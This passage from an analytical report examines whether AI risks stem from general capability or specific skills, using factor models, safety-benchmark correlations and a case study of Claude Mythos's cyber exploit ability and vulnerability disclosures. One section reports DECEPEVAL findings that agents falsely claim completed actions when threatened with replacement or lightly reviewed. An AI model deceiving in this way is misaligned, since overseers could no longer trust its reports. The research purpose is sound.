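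Since no factor depends on both benchmarks, the models don't divide credit between them. Murray and colleagues calculated the total risk for different combinations of Cybench and BountyBench performance, so an analyst could compute a Shapley value for each benchmark. But a benchmark's share would depend heavily on how many factors SaferAI had assigned to it. Assigning the number of attackers to the other benchmark, for example, would have shifted credit to that benchmark.

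Murray and colleagues list this as a limitation. Letting each factor depend on both benchmarks would have required experts to consider every combination of scores. The ransomware model has ten factors and uses five difficulty levels from each benchmark, so each expert already made 50 estimates per round. With 25 combinations per factor, each would have had to make 250. Many of those combinations would also describe AI systems that are unlikely to exist, such as one that solves the hardest BountyBench task but only the easiest on Cybench. Murray and colleagues suggest asking only about likely combinations, or replacing the separate scores with *latent factors*, which are unobserved quantities that researchers infer from the correlations among scores.

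## General capability as the rival explanation

Regression and Shapley values both estimate how much each benchmark in a list contributes to a risk. An analyst can also start by asking whether general capability, the dimension that most benchmarks share, explains the risk by itself. If it does, there is no reason to credit programming or security knowledge in particular, because any benchmark that tracks general capability closely would have predicted the risk about as well. Under this approach, a specific skill gets credit only if including it explains the risk better than general capability alone.

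Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) developed a version of this test in *Safetywashing* for a slightly different purpose. They worried that a company could train a bigger model, see its scores rise on safety benchmarks, and advertise ordinary progress as safety research.

### Safety scores that follow capability

Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and a set of school maths problems, and rescale each benchmark to the same average and spread.
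2. Find the first principal component, which here captured 70.8% of the variance, and use each model's position on it as its capability score.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the capability scores and each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
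| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Avoiding stereotypes in ambiguous cases | BBQ | −0.37 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous knowledge | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

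Ren and colleagues judge what counts as a high correlation against the average correlation among the capability benchmarks, 0.675. A fairer comparison is the correlation between a typical capability benchmark and the component itself, about 0.84 (the square root of 70.8%). The correlations for ETHICS and TruthfulQA are close even to this higher figure.

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with general capability. They classed any correlation below 0.40 as low, including negative ones, which concerned them less because a company can't advertise a score that gets worse as its models improve. For attribution, though, a strong negative correlation is as informative as a strong positive one. They label WMDP, a multiple-choice test about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, "not prone to safetywashing", yet it has one of the closest relationships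 with general capability in the study.

WMDP's correlation with general capability is negative only because the scoring counts wrong answers as safe. General capability accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the variation in how models rank on dangerous knowledge. Anyone who attributes a model's high biology score to unusual training in biology should therefore first check whether the score is higher than the model's general capability would predict. Some of the correlation may come from the format, since several of the capability benchmarks are also multiple-choice tests of knowledge.

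The weaker correlations are less certain. With 26 models, a correlation of −0.31 has a 95% interval from about −0.62 to +0.08, so jailbreak resistance could be unrelated to capability or fall noticeably as capability rises.

The scoring rule matters here, as it did with R-Judge. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on MMLU, while root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of 0.20. The Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a second term that gets smaller as the model gets more questions right. A more accurate model can therefore get a better Brier score without being any better at judging its own confidence.

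### What happens when developers change their methods

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a LessWrong post by several of the paper's authors, discusses the paper. The commenter shash42 objected that the correlations reflect how AI has progressed so far and are little evidence about the benchmarks. Newer models are more capable and have usually also had more safety work, which could make capability and safety scores rise together. If developers started removing dangerous knowledge from their models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive. A researcher could also lower a correlation by picking models that had received more safety training.

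The correlation between general capability and dangerous knowledge could easily reverse. Suppose ten models rank in the same order on both, so the rank correlation is 1. Developers then filter the training data of the five most capable models, and all five fall below the other five on dangerous knowledge. If the order within each group stays the same, the correlation across all ten models drops to −0.52.

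The co-author adamk agreed that the correlations don't show causation and that they depend on which models and capability benchmarks the researcher chooses, but considered them a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models get bigger. The co-author also suggested computing the correlations only among models built with the same techniques, which would bring the correlation in the example back to 1 within each group of five.

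That is a good answer for someone deciding which research to fund, but it removes the data most useful for attribution. Among models built the same way, dangerous knowledge and general capability rise together, so nobody can tell which of them a risk depends on. The filtered models break this correlation because they are capable but lack knowledge about weapons, and an analyst needs such models to separate the two explanations.

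### How latent-factor models work

Ren and colleagues used a weighted average of scores to represent general capability. A latent-factor model instead treats general capability as something unobserved that produces the scores, with some error. In the simplest version, each score is:

score = λ × *g* + error

Here *g* is the model's general capability and λ is the benchmark's loading on *g*. If *g* and the benchmark scores are standardised, λ² is the share of the benchmark's variance that comes from *g*, and the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings.

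A single ability could account for all three correlations in the example with 20 models, but this is hardly evidence that there is only one. A one-factor model has three adjustable loadings and only three correlations to match, so it can fit almost any three positive correlations perfectly. Testing whether one factor is enough requires at least four measurements.

Suppose the researchers have two programming benchmarks and two security benchmarks. If general capability is all they share and every loading is 0.9, all six correlations should be 0.81. If the correlation within each subject is instead 0.90, one factor isn't enough. A *bifactor* model adds a specific factor for each subject, uncorrelated with *g*. A loading of 0.3 on the specific factor would explain the difference, because 0.9² + 0.3² is 0.90. General capability then accounts for 81% of the variance in each score, subject-specific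 skill for 9% and error for 10%.

An important skill can add little to a prediction because it accounts for so little of the variance in benchmark scores. Security skill, for example, might have a correlation of 0.5 with the part of the risk that general capability doesn't explain. If the researchers could remove general capability perfectly from a security score, 19% of the score's variance would remain, and more than half of that would be error. The remainder would have a correlation of only 0.34 with the unexplained risk. Averaging the two security tests would raise that to 0.40.

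### Is the general factor just model size?

A dominant factor could also reflect something other than an ability. Kearns suspected that it mostly reflected model size. He fitted several factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 BBH subtasks. In the standard version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared, and size explained 47% of the differences between language models on that factor.

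His alternative, the "structured capabilities model", lets capabilities depend on the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also relates capability to scores with an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because no model can score above 100% or stay below chance for long. In this version, the dominant factor split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

Kearns takes this as evidence that the dominant factor had been a proxy for size. However, he also fitted a model with the S-shaped curve but without size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve must therefore have broken up the dominant factor. Size still explained between 38% and 55% of the variation in each of the three new factors, so they are not independent of size.

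He then hid one subtask at a time and used the capabilities estimated from the others to predict how the best fifth of models would do on it. The structured model's average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. Its advantage over principal components was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single subtask. Both methods did much better than size alone because models of the same size differ a lot in what they can do, and their scores on other tasks reflect much of that difference. Controlling only for size therefore does not control for general capability.

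### Which factor structure fits best

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures, using more than 4,000 models' answers to individual questions from the leaderboard's six benchmarks. In the table below, RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the observed correlations, and held-out error is the average gap between predicted and actual results on data not used for fitting. Lower is better for both.

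| Structure | RMSEA | Held-out error |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Related benchmark factors, no general factor | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| General factor plus unrelated specific factors (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| General factor plus related specific factors | 0.04 | 0.32 |

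The last structure fitted the observed correlations best but predicted new data badly, which is a typical sign of overfitting. The bifactor model had the lowest held-out error, but only by 0.02 compared with one general factor. Unrelated factors also predicted well, presumably because an AI model's answers on one part of a benchmark predict its answers on the rest. But unrelated factors can't describe the scores correctly, because they imply that scores on different benchmarks are uncorrelated.

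The results favour a general factor plus specific factors, so particular skills could still matter. But each specific factor in this study belongs to one benchmark and covers whatever that benchmark's questions share, which could be a skill, the required answer format or a style of question that some developers train for. Hardy and colleagues also found that some questions were more closely related than any of the six structures could explain.

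The identity of a model's submitter explained about 9% of the variation in scores, more than the model's architecture did. It mostly reflects training choices and record-keeping that the leaderboard doesn't list. If those choices also affect a risk, a specific factor could appear to cause the risk because the same choices influence both.

### Looking at individual questions

A benchmark's total score can conceal questions that measure different things. *Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, models each question separately. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version in which the probability that a model passes a question is:

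P = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty, the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point. A model one unit above a question's difficulty has an 88% chance of passing if *a* is 2, but only 62% if *a* is 0.5. Questions with low discrimination reveal little about which models are better.

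In the multidimensional version, a question can depend on several abilities, each with its own discrimination. *BenchMIRT*, which the non-profit research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, applied this version to 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were about reasoning and ten about safety, but the method wasn't told which were which. It found two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety, and it found the same two when Ai2 repeated the analysis.

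Most benchmarks fell into the categories their names suggest, but BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes, was much more closely related to general reasoning than to safety. One of its questions involves a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. A model can fail it by assuming that old people are bad with phones, or by losing track of who did what. Ren and colleagues had found a similar split within BBQ. Results on questions whose text makes the answer clear had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, compared with −0.37 for the ambiguous ones.

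WMDP was also more closely related to general reasoning than to safety, and models that reasoned better had lower (less safe) scores on it. So two years after shash42's objection, filtering and unlearning had not eliminated the correlation between capability and dangerous knowledge, at least among these 100 models. The objection could still be right, because it was about what could happen if developers used those techniques widely.

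Even questions from the same benchmark can belong to different dimensions. WildJailbreak contains harmful requests and harmless ones that test whether a model refuses too much. The harmful requests were more closely related to safety, and the harmless ones to general reasoning. An analyst who correlates the overall score with a risk could attribute an effect of one dimension to the other.

The number of dimensions depends on what goes into the analysis. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks and needed three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. These explained 77% of the variance between models, compared with 47% for one factor. Models that refused more of the harmful requests in HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests that looked harmful. Differences in models' safety scores therefore partly reflect a general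 readiness to refuse.

Researchers also have to name the dimensions themselves, because factor analysis doesn't label them. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of HarmBench, found that one dimension was too few to explain the answers but could not determine what the additional ones represented. A label such as "security knowledge" needs evidence from outside the factor analysis, for example from an experiment that trains models on security and checks whether their scores on that factor rise.

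### Structural and predictive tests

A specific skill can also be useful for prediction without showing up as a factor. Zhu tested both possibilities for the four benchmarks of paid or agent-like work, which he calls "economic". Both tests used only the 96 model configurations, out of 421 in the data set, that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

In the structural test, Zhu removed the effect of release date and then checked whether the four economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. They did not, because the data supported only one factor. In the predictive test described earlier, three factors predicted a hidden economic benchmark slightly better than a plain average did, reducing the average squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1.

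Zhu attributes the disagreement to the tests' different standards. A pattern counts as a factor only if it accounts for more variance than the largest patterns in random data, while a prediction just has to improve by more than its margin of error.

The bifactor example shows that the structural test can miss real subject-specific skills. Suppose an analyst has 12 benchmarks, four in each of three subjects, and general capability explains 81% of the variance in every score while subject-specific skill explains 9%. The second eigenvalue would be 1 + 3 × 0.90 − 4 × 0.81, or 0.46. The threshold from random data was 1.57 in Zhu's study, and it would stay above 1 however many models the analyst tested. Parallel analysis would therefore always report a single factor, even though the three specific skills are real. A finding of "only one factor" is thus weak evidence against a claim about a specific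 skill.

The predictive result also has limits. Using three factors improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks too, by 0.048 on average, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Zhu also hid only one economic benchmark at a time, keeping the other three as predictors, and did not try hiding all four at once.

Zhu suggests that anyone who launches a benchmark should run both tests. A benchmark that passes both tests measures something new. If it passes only the predictive test, it shares information with other benchmarks, but a single average doesn't capture that information. If it fails both, it is probably measuring general progress again.

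The predictive test can be applied to a risk by predicting how risky some left-out models are, first from a general index and then from the index plus a score for the specific skill. If the second prediction isn't reliably better, the data don't support the claim that the skill adds explanatory power. But a small improvement takes many models to detect. If general capability explains 60% of the variation in a risk and adding a security score raises this to 65%, a study would need about 60 models to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Failing to find an improvement with ten models provides almost no evidence about the skill's effect. The analyst should then report that general capability is sufficient to explain the data, which is a weaker claim than saying that the skill doesn't matter.

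Better prediction after adding the security score isn't conclusive evidence either. An imperfect general index leaves some general capability unmeasured, and a security benchmark can reflect it, as in the example of noisy controls. A simple check is to replace the security score with a score from an unrelated benchmark of similar quality, such as a history test. If that improves the prediction just as much, the original improvement probably has nothing to do with security.

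### Deception among models of similar capability

General capability doesn't explain some of the results in *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). This benchmark measures how often AI agents misrepresent facts they have been given, such as by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that it doesn't exist. Each of its 1,532 pairs of tasks has a neutral version and an "induced" version, which adds a reason or opportunity to deceive, such as a threat of replacement or a reviewer who checks only whether the attachments are there.

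Xu and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of task. The table gives the percentage of tasks with deception in the induced version.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.4 | 43.5 | 98.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6 | 21.9 | 99.5 |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 45.5 | 27.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 36.8 | 31.7 | 47.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 28.0 | 97.1 |
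| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.2 | 68.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.8 | 40.1 | 99.6 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27.1 | 10.7 | 94.0 |

They compared these rates with each model's score on a capability benchmark for similar tasks. In tool use, more capable models generally deceived less. Coding showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction. On long tasks, most rates were too close to 100% for capability to make much visible difference.

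Models with similar capability also behaved very differently. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol scored similarly on the long-task benchmark, but GLM deceived in 94% of the tasks and GPT in 48%. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more often than GPT models did.

If a single factor, whether general capability or a general tendency to deceive, drove deception in the same direction on all three kinds of task, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each. The rank correlation between tool use and long tasks is 0.67, but coding has a correlation of −0.13 with tool use and −0.30 with long tasks. With nine models, none of these correlations is statistically significant, so the data don't rule out a common factor. But a common factor explains the coding results poorly, because the two Claude models that deceived the most in coding were among the most honest in tool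 use.

Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 differ in capability but have almost the same deception rates, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter more here than capability. Because of this similarity, the nine models provide fewer than nine independent data points. The capability scores come from other benchmarks and may miss the relevant abilities, so a specific skill, such as spotting weaknesses in a test suite, could still explain part of the difference in coding.

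The paired design gives clearer evidence than the comparison between models because the same model attempts both versions of a task, which holds capability fixed. The induced version raised deception by an average of 42 percentage points, and on long tasks Grok 4.5's deception rate rose from 3% to nearly 100%. Neither general capability nor any specific skill on its own can explain these increases. At most, an ability to deceive convincingly made the behaviour possible, and the circumstances determined whether the model used that ability.

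Adding inducements sometimes reduced deception. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in tool-use tasks from one (an incentive) to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 59% to 19%, while its rate of outright refusal rose from 24% to 57%. They suggest that the combined inducements made the deceptive purpose of the task more obvious. If so, a capability reduced the risk, since the model had to recognise that purpose before it could refuse.

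## Claude Mythos: exploit skill, general progress and spending

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general sale because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected partners early access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could repair their software first. By October, organisations were disclosing about five times as many serious software flaws per month as in 2025.

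One explanation is that Mythos had a new skill specific to computer security. Another is that it was better at nearly everything, including security. A third is that its users spent more on the search, and would have found many of the same flaws with an older model and the same budget.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

To tell a cybersecurity skill from general progress, an analyst needs to measure both on the same scale. The best available tools are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and its cybersecurity version. The ECI uses the same S-shaped curve as item response theory, but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

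predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which work like a question's difficulty and discrimination. Epoch chooses the values that bring predicted scores closest to the real ones across all models and benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The leading score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so one point corresponds to about 26 days of progress.

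For a maths or programming index, Epoch keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates only C from the benchmarks in that subject. If a model has a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155, it does as well on maths as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 160. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the Cyber ECI, Epoch first adds 34 more and refits the difficulties and slopes.

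This method can detect that one model has jumped ahead in a subject, but not that a whole subject is advancing faster than others. If every new model gained twice as much in cybersecurity as in other subjects, the fit would give the cybersecurity benchmarks steeper slopes, and the Cyber ECI would still rise at the general pace. One unusually good model has much less influence on the slopes, so its lead still shows up in its Cyber ECI.

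### Seven months ahead of the trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) used an early version of the Cyber ECI with about fifteen benchmarks. It put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It put OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released 16 days after the Mythos announcement, about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, but the central estimates suggest that Mythos had a substantial lead over GPT-5.5.

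Others had found no such lead. The essay *How good is Mythos?* put Mythos Preview only a few weeks ahead of the cyber trend and essentially tied with GPT-5.5. Epoch gives two reasons why people concluded this.

First, many of the available benchmarks were too easy. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50%, and one at 160 would score 73%. But models at 180 and 190 would score 95% and 98%, so the same ten-point difference would be hard to tell from noise. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI also used, so Cybench couldn't measure how far ahead it was.

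Second, some testers had used an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through development. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the early checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as GPT-5.5 later did. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that a newer checkpoint completed it in 6 of 10. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the newer checkpoint was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

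One of the results behind Epoch's estimate looks doubtful. SCONE-bench tests whether models can steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. Epoch describes it as a set of 405 contracts and gives Mythos Preview a score of 100%, citing Anthropic's statement that the model exploited every vulnerability tested. But that statement seems to come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), which used a newer version with only 12 contracts. Epoch names SCONE-bench as one of four sources of much of the improvement, so the error, if it is one, could have affected the seven-month estimate.

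### Exploiting a flaw that someone else has found

Most of the benchmarks in the Cyber ECI measure how well a model exploits flaws, which is a different skill from finding them. A model might find a flaw by reading thousands of lines of code and noticing that a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. To exploit the flaw, it has to design an input that uses this mistake to take control of the computer.

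Two newer benchmarks test exploitation alone by giving the model a known flaw. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. All the models could trigger the flaws, but under the standard setup only Mythos Preview could use any of them to run code of its choice, and it succeeded with 21. One other model succeeded with two when run with its own proprietary software. On ExploitGym, which has 898 flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous top model. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself on both benchmarks, though the ExploitBench team checked the results and transcripts.

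Anthropic's own tests show a similar gap. Anthropic asked models to exploit flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's defences removed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Anthropic found that nearly every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When it removed both, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

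When a test supplies the flaw, being better at finding flaws can't explain a higher score, so the case for a real jump in exploit skill is strong. That jump may still have been a by-product of general progress.

### Finding flaws with a larger budget

Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at how many vulnerabilities organisations disclosed. The public CVE catalogue lists these, usually with a severity rating. Epoch counted those rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Mozilla. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

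The increase coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a large rise in spending. The number of flaws disclosed is roughly the number of searches, multiplied by the flaws found per search and the share that people confirm and publish. A rise of 262% means 3.6 times as many disclosures, which could come from 3.6 times as many searches with a model no better than the last one. Carlini and colleagues spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs searching the OpenBSD operating system for flaws, or about $20 per run. At that price, $100 million would pay for five million runs. OpenAI started a similar partner programme in May, which probably increased the number of searches further.

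Spending confounds the comparison because many of the organisations received a better model and a larger budget at the same time. The disclosure counts alone can't show which mattered more.

To separate the two, researchers would have to give an old model and a new one the same budget and the same code. Anthropic did something close to this. It ran each model once from about 7,000 starting points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash the model could cause. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also took complete control of a program in ten cases, which Opus 4.6 never did.

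This suggests that Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws, but the comparison holds the number of runs constant, not the cost. Stanislav Fort, whose company AISLE sells a competing security system, says the price of Mythos is several times that of Opus 4.6. If a Mythos run cost more than about twice as much as an Opus 4.6 run, Opus 4.6 might have caused more of the milder crashes for the same money.

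Fort also argues that much of the skill already existed in cheap models. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes an experiment in which AISLE gave eight small or cheap models a function from the FreeBSD operating system and asked them to look for security problems. The function contained a flaw that Anthropic had showcased, and all eight models found it. But AISLE had already picked out the right function, which is a large part of the work in a system with millions of lines of code. The models also tended to report flaws that weren't there. When AISLE later gave six of them the repaired function, three times each, only one recognised it as safe every time.

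A program that called everything vulnerable would also have found the FreeBSD flaw, so the first result means little without the second. False alarms waste the time of the people who have to check them. By 22 May, Anthropic's scans of open-source projects had found 23,019 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had confirmed 1,726 as valid and developers had patched 97, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026).

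Epoch concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. A model can show that a flaw is real by writing a working exploit, so Mythos Preview's exploit skill may have increased disclosures by saving reviewers time. This makes it harder to tell how much the skills of finding and exploiting flaws each contributed to the disclosures.

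### Disclosures since June

Disclosures have continued to rise. The 21 organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity flaws in June and 2,500 in July, according to Epoch AI (2026). The highest monthly total before Mythos was about 490. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) has more recent figures for all organisations that report to the catalogue:

| Period | High- and critical-severity flaws published |
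|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 1,634 |
| March 2026 | 2,926 |
| April 2026 | 2,561 |
| May 2026 | 3,247 |
| July 2026 | 5,421 |
| October 2026 | 8,492 |
| November 2026 | 7,995 |

The March figure is 79% above the 2025 average, although Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until 7 April. Anthropic and its partners were already using the model by then, which may explain part of the rise. But VulnCheck notes that Mozilla's Firefox team had been using frontier models to look for flaws since February, so some of the increase probably came from earlier models.

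The dates are also publication dates, and a flaw may become public months after someone finds it. Anthropic gives developers up to 135 days before it publishes details. Some flaws in the July figure could therefore have been found in April, when few organisations had access to Mythos, while those in the October figure could have been found with any of several strong models. The totals are good evidence that AI has made finding flaws much easier, but they can't show how much of this is due to Mythos.

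### The case of curl

Results from curl, a data-transfer tool used by billions of devices, show how much these counts depend on effort. Several AI scanners had already examined curl's code when Mythos Preview did so in the spring. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, reports that Mythos found one confirmed vulnerability. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better at finding problems than earlier tools. According to Epoch, the flaw was of low severity and the other four findings were false alarms, which fits poorly with Epoch's view that Mythos produces few false alarms.

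Epoch took the result to mean that earlier AI tools had already found nearly everything in curl that Mythos could find. But a community effort then found many more flaws, and curl's June release fixed 18 of them, according to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026). AISLE's system found several of these, including one that was 25 years old. People found the additional flaws by searching more, with a variety of tools.

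By November, curl's developers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Anthropic's newer scanning service contributed 45 reports that month, but the developers confirmed only five, all of low severity, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. But in September, the same service had found a flaw that could let a malicious server run code on a user's computer. It was only the third flaw the project had rated high severity since 2021. Anthropic hasn't said exactly which model the service uses, so neither result can be credited to Mythos.

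Curl's developers were so overworked that they stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July. A monthly count of curl's reports would therefore fall sharply in July for a reason unrelated to the capabilities of AI models.

### Was the jump specific to cybersecurity?

Chris Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI. In testimony to the US Congress in June, he argued that the new models' cyber skills followed a long-standing trend. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) cites a forecast from early 2025 that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%.

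These figures look close to the trend partly because a score can't exceed 100%. In the ECI formula, capability is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the score to the percentage missed. That logarithm rose by 0.98 as the best scores went from 60% to 80% over about a year, then by 1.20 as they went from 80% to 93% in only a few months. By this measure, Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend in programming too, though a few faulty or memorised questions can make a large difference this close to 100%.

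Meserole also points out that AI systems had been finding unknown flaws since 2024. This supports Epoch's view that Mythos was not the first model to be good at finding them, but it has little bearing on the jump in exploit skill.

AISI's results are some evidence for general progress. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time an expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Data from the research non-profit METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general, so cyber skill had been advancing at about the same pace as programming. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded AISI's trend, but by an uncertain amount, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every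 time.

Anthropic attributes the jump to general progress. Carlini and colleagues say the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for these skills, and that they emerged from improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because an exploit usually requires many steps to go right. If an exploit has ten steps and general progress raises the success rate of each from 60% to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises from 0.6% to 35%. A moderate general improvement would then look like a sudden new skill. But outsiders can't check what was in the training data, and a model could learn a lot about exploits from ordinary code and security reports without training aimed at them.

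A model's lead on the Cyber ECI is evidence of a specific skill in cybersecurity only if it is larger than the model's lead on the general index, because a model that is seven months ahead in everything will be seven months ahead in cybersecurity too. Epoch's June analysis compared Mythos Preview with the cyber trend but didn't compare its leads on the two indexes.

Anthropic has its own version of the general index, based mostly on internal benchmarks, and Mythos Preview was above the trend there as well. Anthropic's models had been improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the acceleration. If progress ran at 2.5 times the old rate for four months, for example, it would be six months ahead of the old trend, almost as far as Mythos Preview was ahead in cybersecurity. Anthropic attributes the acceleration to advances by its human researchers.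 It also warns that the result depends on which benchmarks it includes, and that few of them are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

That comparison uses only Anthropic's own earlier models, which may have been behind the industry. The writer Ramez Naam converted the scores to Epoch's general index and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them, and that progress across the industry had not accelerated. According to thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disputes that this analysis is meaningful.

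A rough comparison with OpenAI suggests that some of Claude Mythos's exploit skill was specific to cybersecurity, because Anthropic's lead was larger there than in general capability. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by one point on the general index (ProPakistani, 2026), or about a month of progress. On the cyber index, Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 came out half a month later, so the difference in capability was about three and a half months.

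The estimate could easily be wrong because the models on the two indices differ. Fable 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and probably more capable, which would overstate Anthropic's general lead, while GPT-5.5 Pro is a stronger version of GPT-5.5, which would understate that lead. Epoch's interval for Mythos Preview is also ten months wide, so the data are consistent with a cyber lead no larger than the general one.

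## Changing one capability at a time

Comparisons between released models did not settle the Mythos question because Mythos Preview differed from its predecessors in almost every respect. An experiment can do better by changing one thing and holding the rest constant.

Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on the same data, but leave out material on computer security for the second. The first copy scores 80 on a security test and breaks into 40% of simulated networks. The second scores 50 and breaks into 25%. Both score 70 on programming. The copies have the same size, developer and training budget, so none of these can explain the gap in break-ins. If security skill is the only relevant difference, the 30-point loss in that skill lowered the break-in rate by 15 percentage points.

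This reasoning depends on three conditions:

- The change must alter the target capability. If the second copy had also scored 80 on security, an equal break-in rate would reveal nothing about security skill.
- It must leave other capabilities alone. If programming had fallen to 60, some of the drop in break-ins might be due to that.
- It must not affect the risk by any other route. A model that has read less about hacking might refuse more requests to hack, for example, and so break in less often for a reason unrelated to skill.

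Researchers can test whether the security score fell and whether each other skill they think of stayed the same. They can't test for every possible side effect, so the claim that only one capability changed always rests partly on argument.

When the risk involves people, an experiment can also overcome the shortage of models, because researchers can randomly assign thousands of people to different versions of one model and treat each person as a data point.

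### What makes a chatbot persuasive

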